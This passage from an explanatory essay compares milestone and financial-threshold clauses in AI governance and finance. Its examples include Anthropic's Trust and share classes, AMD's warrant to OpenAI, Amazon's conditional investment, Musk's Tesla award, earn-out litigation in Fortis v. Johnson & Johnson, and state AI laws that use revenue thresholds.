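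*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that at least 75% of the board must also approve a change to the certificate that affects the Trust. On a board of five, that means four votes, so once the Trust had chosen three directors, at least two of them would have to agree. The Trust can remove those directors if it dislikes how they vote.

That protection is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the stockholder vote as a "failsafe" against the trustees. If the Trust's directors can block an amendment, stockholders who have lost confidence in the trustees may be unable to act. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been describing the Trust Agreement, a separate contract that was not public. Stockholders might be able to weaken the Trust through that agreement without changing the certificate.

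The company and certain long-standing stockholders can also enforce the Trust's terms. At first, this looked to the post's author like another way to subvert the Trust. In a later comment, the author passed on unverified advice that this power is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. The author had also come to see the voting thresholds as reasonable, but still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement or let someone independent read it.

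Anthropic defends the stockholder vote by arguing that the Trust is an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. This is a good argument for allowing amendments early on. It also supports raising the thresholds later, since experience should reduce the need for changes. It does not justify making outsiders accept the terms of the Trust Agreement without being able to check them.

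A less noticed term in the March 2025 version of the certificate, absent from the 2023 version, limits what the Trust's directors can do once elected. For decisions listed in a separate agreement with investors, the board may need the support of either the preferred stockholders' own director or at least 61% of all directors. Three directors out of five are 60%, so the Trust's three directors would have fallen just short of approving such a decision on their own. Four out of seven would fall further short, at 57%. How much this matters depends on which decisions are listed. If they include replacing the chief executive, the Trust's directors could hold most of the seats and still be unable to make a board's most important decision on their own.

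### A second set of controlling votes

When Anthropic prepared to list its shares in 2026, it kept the Trust but balanced its power with a single Class F share, which will give the seven co-founders 50.1% of general stockholder votes. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders keep this majority even if Anthropic issues more shares, so unlike the Trust's rights, it does not depend on any milestone.

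The Class F share has the dominant vote in electing the directors whom the Trust does not choose, while Class T shares have no vote on general stockholder matters. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes, so the size of their investments gives them no voting power against the founders or the Trust.

Employees will receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. thezvi says the allocation is almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. If thezvi is right that founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, the original criticism needs revising, because the people best placed to undo the Trust are now insiders rather than outside investors who want a return. Many of these insiders have promised to give away much of their wealth, and they may be more sympathetic to the Trust's purpose,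 but the Trust was supposed to be a check on them too.

The Trust's control of the board was meant to make the board more independent of management, but it has also let a manager help select board candidates. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that this control makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

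The listing documents also provide for the loss of either special class. Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. If the Class T stock ended up with someone who did not share Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the terms on the company's public benefit purpose, but the trustees could no longer remove directors who neglected that duty.

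### AMD's warrant to OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy AMD processors that would use six gigawatts of electricity. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at a set price of one cent each.

According to AMD's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the shares covered by OpenAI's warrant vest, or become available, in instalments called tranches. The first vests when the first gigawatt is deployed, and the others follow as purchases approach six gigawatts. Vesting also requires AMD's share price to reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600, and OpenAI to meet technical and commercial milestones that allow AMD to ship at scale.

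If every tranche vested, OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for shares worth $96 billion at $600 each. In effect, AMD is offering its customer a large discount, paid in shares and only if the purchases go ahead. The price targets protect AMD's other shareholders. AMD's shares cost about $165 just before the announcement, so anyone who held them until they reached $600 would have more than tripled their money, even with part of the company going to OpenAI.

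OpenAI would receive a smaller reward if only its purchases or only AMD's share price reached the required level. If AMD reached $600 a share but OpenAI stopped at three gigawatts, the tranches for later deployments would not vest. The final tranche would not vest if OpenAI bought all six gigawatts but the shares never rose above $300.

The warrant gives OpenAI a stake in a supplier but not control of it. A tenth of the votes can matter in a close election but doesn't entitle OpenAI to choose directors. OpenAI can also sell shares it has acquired and use the money to pay for more computing, so the warrant is a form of financing as well as a discount.

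### Amazon's conditional investment

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met. The $35 billion reportedly depends on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI.

Neither condition is a sum of money, so this is not strictly an economic milestone clause, but it does move a very large sum in response to a commercial event. It also reverses the effect of AGI in OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft. Microsoft would have lost its rights if AGI was reached, whereas this backer would have to pay and would receive more shares in return.

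OpenAI would gain from an early finding of AGI under both contracts, so it matters who decides whether AGI has been reached. A public offering needs much less interpretation, because anyone can check whether a company's shares trade on an exchange. This alternative could therefore spare the companies an argument over AGI, as long as OpenAI lists first. Drafters would still have to specify whether filing the documents is enough or trading must have begun, and whether a merger with a listed company counts.

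The public offering condition also gives Amazon some protection, because a listed company has to publish audited accounts and Amazon could sell its OpenAI shares more easily. But OpenAI controls much of the timing, and the prospect of $35 billion gives it a reason to list sooner.

### Musk's awards at Tesla and SpaceX

Tesla's shareholders approved the largest of these awards in November 2025. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, can earn up to 423.7 million shares in 12 equal tranches over ten years. According to the proxy statement Tesla sent shareholders before the vote, each tranche requires the company to reach a new level of market value and meet one operating target that Musk has not already used for another tranche.

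The market value thresholds rise from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion. The operating targets include 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, one million robots delivered and one million robotaxis in service. The other operating targets are levels of adjusted profit (before interest, tax and certain other costs), rising from $50 billion to $400 billion a year.

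The first tranche shows how the conditions work. Suppose Tesla reaches a market value of $2 trillion with about 3.33 billion shares, and has also delivered its 20 millionth vehicle.

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the tranche | 423.7 million ÷ 12 | 35.3 million |
| Share price | $2 trillion ÷ 3.33 billion | about $600 |
| Value before deduction | 35.3 million × $600 | $21.2 billion |
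| Deduction | 35.3 million × $334.09 | $11.8 billion |
| Value to Musk | $21.2 billion − $11.8 billion | $9.4 billion |

The deduction of $334.09 a share was Tesla's share price when the board made the award, so Musk gains only from the increase since then. He must also stay in a senior position for at least seven and a half years before he owns any of the shares outright.

Musk wanted the award partly for the votes it would give him. He told investors in October 2025 that he wanted enough influence over Tesla to avoid losing control of the "robot army" it might build. The full award could bring his stake to about a quarter of the company. He presented his voting power as a safety measure, since he could resist shareholders who wanted to misuse the robots. But the award gives no power to any trustee or public body, and Musk can keep both the votes and the money.

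SpaceX, the rocket company that bought xAI in February 2026, has also tied awards for Musk to its market value and other goals. Its stock-market listing had already concentrated power in his hands, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes, so more votes would matter less to him there.

### Public control and private reward

The five arrangements differ more in what they transfer than in how they measure success.

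| Arrangement | Main condition | What changes hands | Who gains | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | $6 billion raised, or a date | Right to elect directors | Trustees with no financial stake | Public control |
| AMD's warrant | Chip deployment and AMD's share price | Shares at a nominal price | OpenAI | Commercial reward |
| Amazon's second payment | Public offering or AGI | Cash in exchange for shares | OpenAI and Amazon | Investment |
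| Tesla's award | Market value and operating targets | Shares with votes | Musk | Pay and personal control |
| SpaceX's awards | Market value and other goals | Shares | Musk | Pay |

Anthropic separated voting power from financial reward. Its trustees can't profit by getting the company to a milestone sooner, and their power doesn't grow with the share price. Tesla's award gives one person both votes and money. This gives him a strong incentive to make the company more valuable, but no additional duty to anyone outside it.

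A market-based trigger can still serve a public purpose. After each 50% rise in its share price, Anthropic may give more shares to a subsidiary that has a public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, which also has a public purpose, received a warrant in OpenAI's recapitalisation. Whether the public benefits depends on who receives the shares and what they must do with them.

The parties also differ in how much they can influence the measure. Anthropic's trustees do not raise its money. OpenAI can affect AMD's share price by placing orders but does not run AMD. Musk runs Tesla, speaks for it and has a very large audience.

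### Does market value move too much with sentiment?

A company's market value can change a lot while its business stays the same. AMD's shares rose about 24% on the day it announced the OpenAI deal, before it had delivered any of the processors. Investors had good reason to expect more sales, but the announcement brought the share price closer to targets meant to reward later success. Tesla's shares are "notoriously volatile" and can depend on Musk's latest social media post, according to The Straits Times. A chief executive with an award tied to market value has an obvious reason to encourage optimism.

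Tesla's market value has to meet each threshold on average over both six months and 30 days, which makes it harder for a short burst of investor enthusiasm to meet one. If the company spent five months at $1.6 trillion and then one month at $2.4 trillion, its six-month average would be only about $1.73 trillion, below the $2 trillion threshold. To meet that threshold, it would have to spend the last three months at $2.4 trillion or the last month at $4 trillion.

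The 30-day average guards against the opposite problem, where a company that was very valuable a few months ago can meet the six-month test even though its shares have since fallen.

Averages offer much less protection against a boom that lasts for years, and they don't distinguish a company's own success from a general rise in share prices. Tesla was worth about $1.1 trillion at the time of the award. If its value grew by 7% a year, an ordinary return for shares, it would pass $2 trillion in just under nine years, within the award's ten-year term. To correct for this, drafters could compare the company with a stock-market index or raise the threshold each year.

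Another weakness is that market value depends on the number of shares as well as their price. A company worth $1.8 trillion could reach $2 trillion by buying a business worth $200 billion with new shares, without making its existing shareholders any better off. A share price target, like AMD's, avoids this problem, but a company can sometimes raise its share price by buying back its own shares. Contracts can adjust for both new shares and buybacks.

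Operating targets, such as vehicle deliveries, give more protection because investor enthusiasm alone can't meet them. The number of tranches Musk earns is the smaller of two counts: the market value thresholds Tesla has passed and the operating targets it has met. If a boom took Tesla's market value to $4 trillion, the company would have passed five thresholds. If it had met only two operating targets, Musk would earn two tranches, and he would earn the other three only as Tesla met more targets.

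The protection depends on how demanding the targets are. An adjusted profit of $50 billion would be about three times what Tesla earned on that measure in 2024, so reaching it would require a much larger or more profitable business. The vehicle target is easier because it includes every car Tesla has ever delivered, and there were already about eight million when the board proposed the award. At 1.7 million a year, Tesla would deliver the other 12 million in about seven years without increasing production. It could also attract more software subscribers by cutting the price, even if that reduced its profit.

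Pairing two tests works best when they are independent. In AMD's case they are closely connected, because a large order from OpenAI counts towards the deployment targets and tends to lift the share price. The second condition still prevents OpenAI from collecting shares for purchases it never makes, but it is weaker evidence that AMD has succeeded with other customers.

Swings in investor sentiment do more harm when a clause transfers control than when it awards shares. Shares that an executive earns in a boom reduce other shareholders' stake, but a new board majority created by a temporary price may make decisions that nobody can reverse when the price falls. Anthropic reduced this risk by tying its clause to money raised. Investors' enthusiasm also affects fundraising, and probably helped Anthropic pass $6 billion so early, but the company keeps the cash when that enthusiasm fades. The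 clause also had a fixed date, so the Trust would have gained its right to a majority by May 2027 even if investors had lost interest in AI.

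## Objections to money as a trigger, and the replies, since December 2024

The $100 billion test became public in December 2024, which let people outside the two companies ask for the first time whether a sum of money is a sensible way to decide who controls or profits from AI. Critics object that profit is a poor measure of what a system can do, that it arrives too late, and that companies can manipulate it. Most of the replies concern the alternatives, which also have serious problems.

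### Does profit measure capability?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to defining AGI by economic value at all. They argue that such definitions reduce complex social, scientific and engineering questions to purely economic ones. They add that the $100 billion test, if the reports of it are true, departs significantly from the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

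Profit depends on prices, costs and competition as well as on technology. Suppose a developer's system completes 10 billion tasks a year, at a price of $5 and a cost of $2 each. The developer earns $30 billion a year and reaches a total of $100 billion in a little over three years. If a rival releases an equally good system and the price falls to $2.50, the developer earns $5 billion a year and needs twenty years to reach the same total, even though its system is just as capable.

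A company can also make $100 billion without AI. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated Saudi Aramco's annual profits at more than 0.1% of gross world product, or over $80 billion. At that rate, Aramco's total profits would pass $100 billion within two years.

OpenAI's position in 2026 provides a practical test. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Given suitable tools, a model at this level can find unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in many heavily defended systems and without step-by-step human help. OpenAI had never placed a model at this level before. In one assessment, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself.

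If the profit test had still been in force and had required earned profits, it would not have been met. OpenAI expected about $4 billion of revenue in 2024. Even if revenue had grown fivefold in 2025 and tripled in 2026, it would have totaled only $84 billion over the three years, before costs. The company also did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

Under the version based on achievable profit, OpenAI would have had to show that its technology could generate about $100 billion in profit. Its cybersecurity results provide very little evidence of whether it could. They may have made large profits less likely in the short term, because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, which restricted sales of the more dangerous capability.

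OpenAI was worth about $500 billion by October 2025, so a clause triggered by that market value would have taken effect almost a year before the Astra announcement, and for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity.

This is good evidence that profit does not track dangerous capabilities. It is weaker evidence against the Microsoft and OpenAI clause, which the companies wrote to divide commercial rights. Astra would not have met the Charter's definition of AGI on these grounds either, since breaking into computers is only a small part of economically valuable work. Anyone who wants a particular danger to trigger a clause has to name that danger in it.

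Using an indirect measure is not a mistake in itself. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that the law routinely uses proxies to decide when rules apply. A proxy's value depends on how closely it follows the thing the drafters care about. In a return cap, money is not a proxy, because the cap exists to limit how much investors receive. The objection is much stronger when a clause uses profit to decide whether a machine has become as capable as a person.

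### Too late or too speculative

If AI produces enormous profits, they may arrive long after the technology that made them possible. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that a new technology affects the economy only as companies develop products, train workers and reorganise themselves around it. This took decades for electricity and computing, and they expect the same of AI. They conclude that people could meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

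Sales have grown faster than that history might suggest. Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of $81 billion in November 2026, less than four years after it first offered Claude to the public. But revenue from early customers can grow quickly while most of the economy has barely changed. Anthropic also still made an operating loss in the first half of that year. A company can therefore meet a revenue threshold years before it meets a profit threshold.

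Some risks appear before a model earns any revenue. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The model was still unreleased, so no customer had paid for it. A clause triggered by Astra's profits could not have taken effect by the time OpenAI was deciding how to contain the model.

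A clause can instead use what a system could earn, as the Microsoft and OpenAI contract reportedly did. This allows an earlier decision, but it relies on a forecast rather than accounts, and the party that stands to lose can dispute every assumption in the forecast. It is difficult for drafters to find a figure that is available early and that an auditor can check.

Some financial measures come early, however. Developers raise money before they spend it and pay for computing before they have a finished model. Anthropic's Trust gained its right to a board majority when the money raised passed a threshold, well before the company had a profitable quarter.

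How much a late trigger matters depends on the clause. The windfall clause is meant to share extreme profits, so nothing is lost if it takes effect only once they exist. But a clause that transfers control of a dangerous system could take effect too late to be useful.

### What happened in Fortis v. Johnson & Johnson

The best evidence on manipulation comes from earn-outs, the extra payments a seller receives if a company performs well enough after its sale. They are much older than AI milestone clauses and have produced many more disputes. The buyer, who would owe the money, usually runs the business after the sale. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) describes a common dispute in which the seller accuses the buyer of deliberately depressing performance to avoid paying.

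One of the largest such cases began in February 2019, when the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, which made surgical robots. J&J paid $3.4 billion in cash and promised up to $2.35 billion more for reaching ten milestones between 2020 and 2024. It also promised to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach them, in line with its usual practice for its own priority medical devices.

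*Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened after J&J bought Auris. Within weeks, J&J set Auris's main robot, iPlatform, against its own robot, Verb, in an internal contest. iPlatform won, but J&J combined the two projects and used iPlatform as a source of parts for Verb. The original plan was to get approval for simple operations first and add harder ones later, but J&J tried to build a full-featured product straight away, which allegedly made approval more difficult. It also stopped rewarding employees for reaching some of the milestones, and eventually shelved the robot. No milestone was met on time, so J&J paid none of the $2.35 billion.

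Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former shareholders, and in September 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery awarded them more than $1 billion. The court compared J&J's treatment of iPlatform with its treatment of Velys, an orthopaedic robot that J&J had prioritised, and found that J&J had not made the promised effort. It also found fraud over a separate $100 million milestone. J&J's chief executive had presented that payment as almost certain, but had not mentioned a recent patient death in a study of a device the milestone depended on.

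J&J's one remaining strong argument concerned iPlatform's first milestone. The contract tied that milestone to a type of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval known as 510(k), for devices similar to one already on the market. The FDA then required iPlatform to use a different route, De Novo, which is meant for new kinds of device. The Court of Chancery decided that J&J should have pursued De Novo approval and treated it as equivalent.

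The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed on that point in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). Every contract in Delaware includes an unwritten duty of good faith, but courts use it only to fill gaps left by events that the parties could not have anticipated. The FDA had publicly signalled a policy change, and the contract left the risk of such developments with the sellers. *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, reports that the Chancery award had included about $300 million for the first milestone.

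The Supreme Court upheld most of the rest. Once iPlatform had its first approval, it could have served as the existing device for later 510(k) applications, so J&J still had to work towards the later milestones. The final judgment, entered two weeks after the appeal, was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis.

The case supports the charge that people manipulate milestones, but most of the milestones in dispute were regulatory approvals. J&J could miss the targets by changing its research priorities, without falsifying its accounts or holding back sales. A developer could avoid a capability milestone in the same way.

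A court was able to compare J&J's conduct with the company's past practice and order it to pay a large sum. But almost seven years had passed since the sale, the appeal alone had taken 16 months, and nobody could restore the robot's chance in the market. An AI model can be out of date within a year, so money awarded that late would be a poor substitute for access to technology.

### How often earn-outs pay

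SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) covers 100 sales outside the life sciences that closed between 2021 and mid-2024, and nearly 350 life sciences deals since 2008. SRS Acquiom represents selling shareholders after their company is sold, so it sees which payments arrive.

| | Deals outside the life sciences | Life sciences deals |
|---|---|---|
| How often buyers paid something | 59% of deals | 22% of milestones that had come due |
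| Share of the possible money paid | 21% so far | 19% of the amount that had come due |

The first row compares whole deals with single milestones, so the 59% and 22% are not directly comparable. The second row is more useful, and shows that sellers in both groups received only about a fifth of the money they might have earned.

Disputes are also common, with parties contesting at least 28% of earn-outs, according to SRS Acquiom. Of the deals that paid something, 17% needed a renegotiation to avoid a lawsuit, or about one in ten of all deals with an earn-out. Like OpenAI's thresholds, some earn-outs remained unsettled after the parties signed the contract.

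None of these figures measures manipulation directly. Buyers and sellers often agree on an earn-out because the seller is more optimistic about the business, so many targets would be missed even if every buyer behaved perfectly. Charles River Associates also mentions new competitors, changes in regulation and economic downturns, any of which can cause a business to miss its target even when the buyer tries hard. A court has to work out why the target was missed, often from the buyer's records alone.

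The evidence applies most directly to clauses under which a company loses money or rights when a business it controls reaches the threshold. Examples are a windfall clause, under which a developer would owe more if it reported higher profits, and a free licence that ends at a certain revenue. Under the profit test in the Microsoft and OpenAI contract, by contrast, OpenAI ran the business and wanted to reach the threshold, so Microsoft had more reason to fear an inflated forecast than depressed earnings.

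Drafters can reduce these risks by specifying how to calculate the figures, excluding unusual transactions and giving both sides access to the books. But Charles River Associates notes that even when a contract specifies the method, measuring performance can depend partly on managers' decisions.

### Events that neither party controls

Catastrophe bonds avoid much of this problem. An insurer sells the bond to investors, who receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. In some of these bonds, the trigger is a physical measurement, such as an earthquake's magnitude or a hurricane's wind speed at a named location. Neither the insurer nor the investors can influence the earthquake or hurricane, and an independent agency usually takes the measurement.

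A bond might pay an insurer if the wind at a certain station reaches 200 kilometres an hour. If a hurricane destroys a port but the wind at the station reaches only 190, the insurer gets nothing from the bond, even though it owes its customers a great deal. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk, and they accept it because the measurement is quick and hard to dispute. Critics see the same weakness in profit as a measure of AGI, but insurers have years of records to estimate how often wind speed and damage will diverge, while nobody has comparable records on profit and AGI.

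Payments for the approval of a new drug or medical device fall between the two. The regulator is independent, and it is usually clear whether it has given approval. But the buyer decides how much to spend on trials, when to apply and whether to continue. In the J&J case, the regulator's independence did not protect the sellers from the buyer, which had to build the robot and apply for approval. The precise wording of the first milestone hurt the sellers because it named a regulatory route that was no longer available.

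An AI clause could face the same difficulty if it named a specific benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Developers may stop using a benchmark, or discover that models saw the answers in training. OpenAI was worried about the second problem when it tested Astra, so it built an internal benchmark from 20 more recent security flaws. That was scientifically reasonable, but a commercial partner with billions of dollars at stake might object to a test that OpenAI had designed and run itself.

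The nearest equivalent to a weather station would be an outside body that owned the tests, kept them secret and had the right to update them. The contract would have to name that body, provide for a successor and specify what happens if the developer refuses access.

### What happens close to the threshold

When a valuable right depends on a single number, both parties have a reason to influence that number. Suppose a partner's exclusive rights end once a developer makes an annual profit of $10 billion, and that ending them a year earlier is worth $4 billion to the developer. In December, the developer expects a profit of $9.7 billion for the year. By postponing $300 million of spending until January, it can reach the threshold and gain $4 billion. Spending that brings in no immediate revenue, which could include safety testing, is the cheapest to postpone.

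The partner has the opposite incentive. If it also supplies the developer's computing, as Microsoft did for OpenAI, it could charge more or refuse a discount near the end of the year. A price increase of a few hundred million dollars would do little harm to the relationship compared with the value of another year of exclusive rights.

Much of this incentive comes from counting each year's profit separately. If the clause measured total profit since signing, and the developer were earning $10 billion a year, a shortfall of $300 million would delay the change by only 11 days. Moving the spending would then be worth about $120 million to the developer instead of $4 billion. The developer would still be tempted, but many ordinary business considerations would outweigh the gain.

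A gradual clause works even better. In the windfall clause's 20% bracket, a company that earned an extra $300 million would owe $60 million of it and keep $240 million. It could still try to hide profits, as companies do from tax authorities, but it would have no special reason to stay just below a threshold. Some rights are harder to divide than money, although a clause can transfer board seats one at a time or end a partner's exclusivity for one product before another.

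Developers would still have an incentive to manipulate a trigger based on capability instead of money. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if regulation applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties or disclose them. That is arguably worse than a reason to rearrange accounts, because the public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks of advanced models.

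If a developer gains when a milestone is declared met, it will be tempted to announce success too soon. Kapoor and Narayanan describe "enormous incentives" for AI companies to declare that some future system is AGI, because the companies have promised AGI to investors and failing to deliver it could hurt their valuations. A clause that gave the developer full control of its technology on the day of the announcement would add to the temptation.

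### Is AGI any easier to judge?

The main argument for money as a trigger is that a judge can read audited accounts, whereas experts have never agreed on what AGI is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. The definitions they collect include those of the AI researcher François Chollet, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, among others. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed another in *A Definition of AGI* (2025).

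| Definition | What the system must do | What a court would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Which work counts, and how to compare the results |
| Chollet | Learn new skills efficiently and solve problems it was not designed or trained for | Which problems are really new to the system |
| Marcus | Succeed at three of five proposed tasks, one of which is making coffee in a stranger's home | Whether it succeeded at each task |
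| Suleyman and Bhaskar | Perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans | What all the skills are, and who is best at each |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Whether the chosen tests measure this fairly |

These definitions can give opposite answers about the same system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning efficiency did not. Economic definitions gave no answer because there was too little evidence that AI was replacing human labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored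 the definitions himself, and no one has yet repeated the exercise independently, but a small change to the scoring would be unlikely to make such different definitions agree.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain why a better definition may not help. They divide existing definitions into three groups. No one can check a definition based on a system's effects on the world until companies have used the system. Definitions based on its internal workings are hard to test because outsiders can't easily observe understanding or reasoning. Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmarks, and developers can raise a system's scores on those without making it useful.

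These critics show that the most common alternative to money is also weak, but they do not make a case for money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject economic definitions along with the rest. Profit is also an effect on the world, so it has the flaw that Kapoor and Narayanan find in the first group.

Disagreement among researchers also does not stop two companies from choosing a definition for their own contract. Hendrycks and co-authors base their definition on tests that psychologists have used to measure human abilities, such as reading, writing and speed. A contract could name the tests, set a passing score and appoint an examiner. A judge would then only have to read the result. The losing party could still complain that the tests had missed something important, but it would have agreed to them.

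Courts can also apply vague standards if they have something to compare against. In the J&J case, the judge interpreted "commercially reasonable efforts" by looking at how the company had treated Velys, another of its robots. A court asked whether an AI system outperformed humans at most valuable work could compare it with human workers, but it would need evidence from thousands of occupations.

Accounts are easier to judge, but parties can still dispute them, for example over whether to use gross or net revenue. An independent accountant can usually resolve this kind of dispute by applying a written rule. The case for relying on accounts is much weaker when a contract depends on achievable profit, because an auditor cannot verify future profit. The reported test for sufficient AGI therefore resembled an accounting measure but lacked the main advantage of one.

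Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, argues that people should stop using the term AGI and name the specific development they mean, such as the full automation of AI research. A contract written this way would connect the trigger to the reason for changing the parties' rights. For example, a partner might reasonably lose access to new models once AI systems could design their successors without human help. The parties would still have to define "full automation", but that is a narrower question than whether a machine is generally intelligent.

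Aguilera Briones adds that the choice of definition matters less if the wrong people control it. He proposes asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it. The same questions apply to a sum of money. A $100 billion threshold is easy for outsiders to check if it refers to audited profits, but hard if it refers to a forecast that only the two interested companies can see.

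### Revenue and spending thresholds in law

Legislators face a similar choice when they decide which AI developers to regulate. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reported in August that three states had enacted laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced AI. These laws also use financial thresholds, but for a different purpose from the profit test in the Microsoft and OpenAI contract.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets thresholds for both computing power and revenue. A company becomes a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish some information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Only the large ones must also publish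 and follow a detailed framework for managing catastrophic risks.

California's law uses revenue to separate companies that can afford the heavier duties from those that might struggle with them, much as model licences do, and not as a sign that a model is dangerous or intelligent. Illinois's SB 315 also uses revenue. California's legislators chose gross revenue, which avoids disputes over costs and covers developers that are growing fast but losing money, such as OpenAI, which a profit threshold could have exempted for years.

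Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus regulation on the company rather than the model. They criticise an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more time on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

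They also list several reasons why training computation is difficult to count. A developer may use one model to produce training data for another, restart a failed run, or try a technique that doesn't work. Regulators would have to decide whether each of these counted, and different states might decide differently, so computation thresholds can cause accounting disputes just as monetary ones can.

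Their sample law instead covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current year. They expect legislators to revise this threshold less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The threshold would also spare small companies, and the duties could cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection of research secrets or sabotage by an employee.

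The choice of measure can change which developers a rule covers, as the three invented developers in the table show. Each has trained a model above California's computing threshold. The last column applies a hypothetical rule that covers developers with annual profits above $1 billion.

| Developer | Revenue | AI research spending | Profit or loss | California's heavier duties | Sample $1 billion spending rule | Imaginary profit rule |
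|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | $15 billion | $20 billion | −$12 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| New laboratory with no product | $0 | $2 billion | −$2.1 billion | No | Yes | No |
| Software company with one advanced model | $6 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes | No | Yes |

A revenue threshold works least well for a new laboratory, which could build a very powerful system before it had any customers. Under California's law, the heavier duties would not apply to it until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. A spending threshold would cover it much sooner. A profit threshold works worst overall, because it leaves out the two companies that spend the most on advanced AI.

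Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a developer could divide its research among several companies to stay below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, in areas such as banking and bankruptcy. They also expect such an attempt to be easy to spot, because only a few companies are plausibly at the forefront of AI.

Deciding which spending counts is a more serious difficulty. Their sample definition covers research whose express or foreseeable aim is a broadly capable model, with adaptability or reasoning comparable to typical human cognition. This wording brings back some of the vagueness that a financial threshold was supposed to avoid. It is still easier to apply than a test for AGI, because a regulator has to establish what the developer is trying to build, not whether it has succeeded.

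They worry more about dangerous abilities spreading to smaller developers. If a company that spent $50 million could build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold would not cover the company. They admit they have no very good answer. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the most advanced systems would create risks of their own. Society, they add, would also have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

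The use of revenue in law supports the claim that officials can apply financial thresholds, but it offers much less support for using profit to settle who owns a technology. If California's threshold is slightly wrong, a company either has to publish a safety framework it might have avoided or doesn't publish one it should have, and legislators can correct the figure for everyone. In a private contract, the same error could deprive one party of rights worth billions of dollars, and the party that benefits would have to agree to any correction.

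## How OpenAI's thresholds were renegotiated and removed, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to give its investors ordinary shares instead of capped returns, and Microsoft wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's models even after AGI arrived. Each company could refuse the other's change, but they agreed to both in October 2025. Six months later, they also stopped making OpenAI's payments depend on AGI.

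### What each company needed

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began reviewing it in October 2024. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, prompted OpenAI to change the plan. In 2025 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would continue to control.

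In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in May with its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), accusing the group of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

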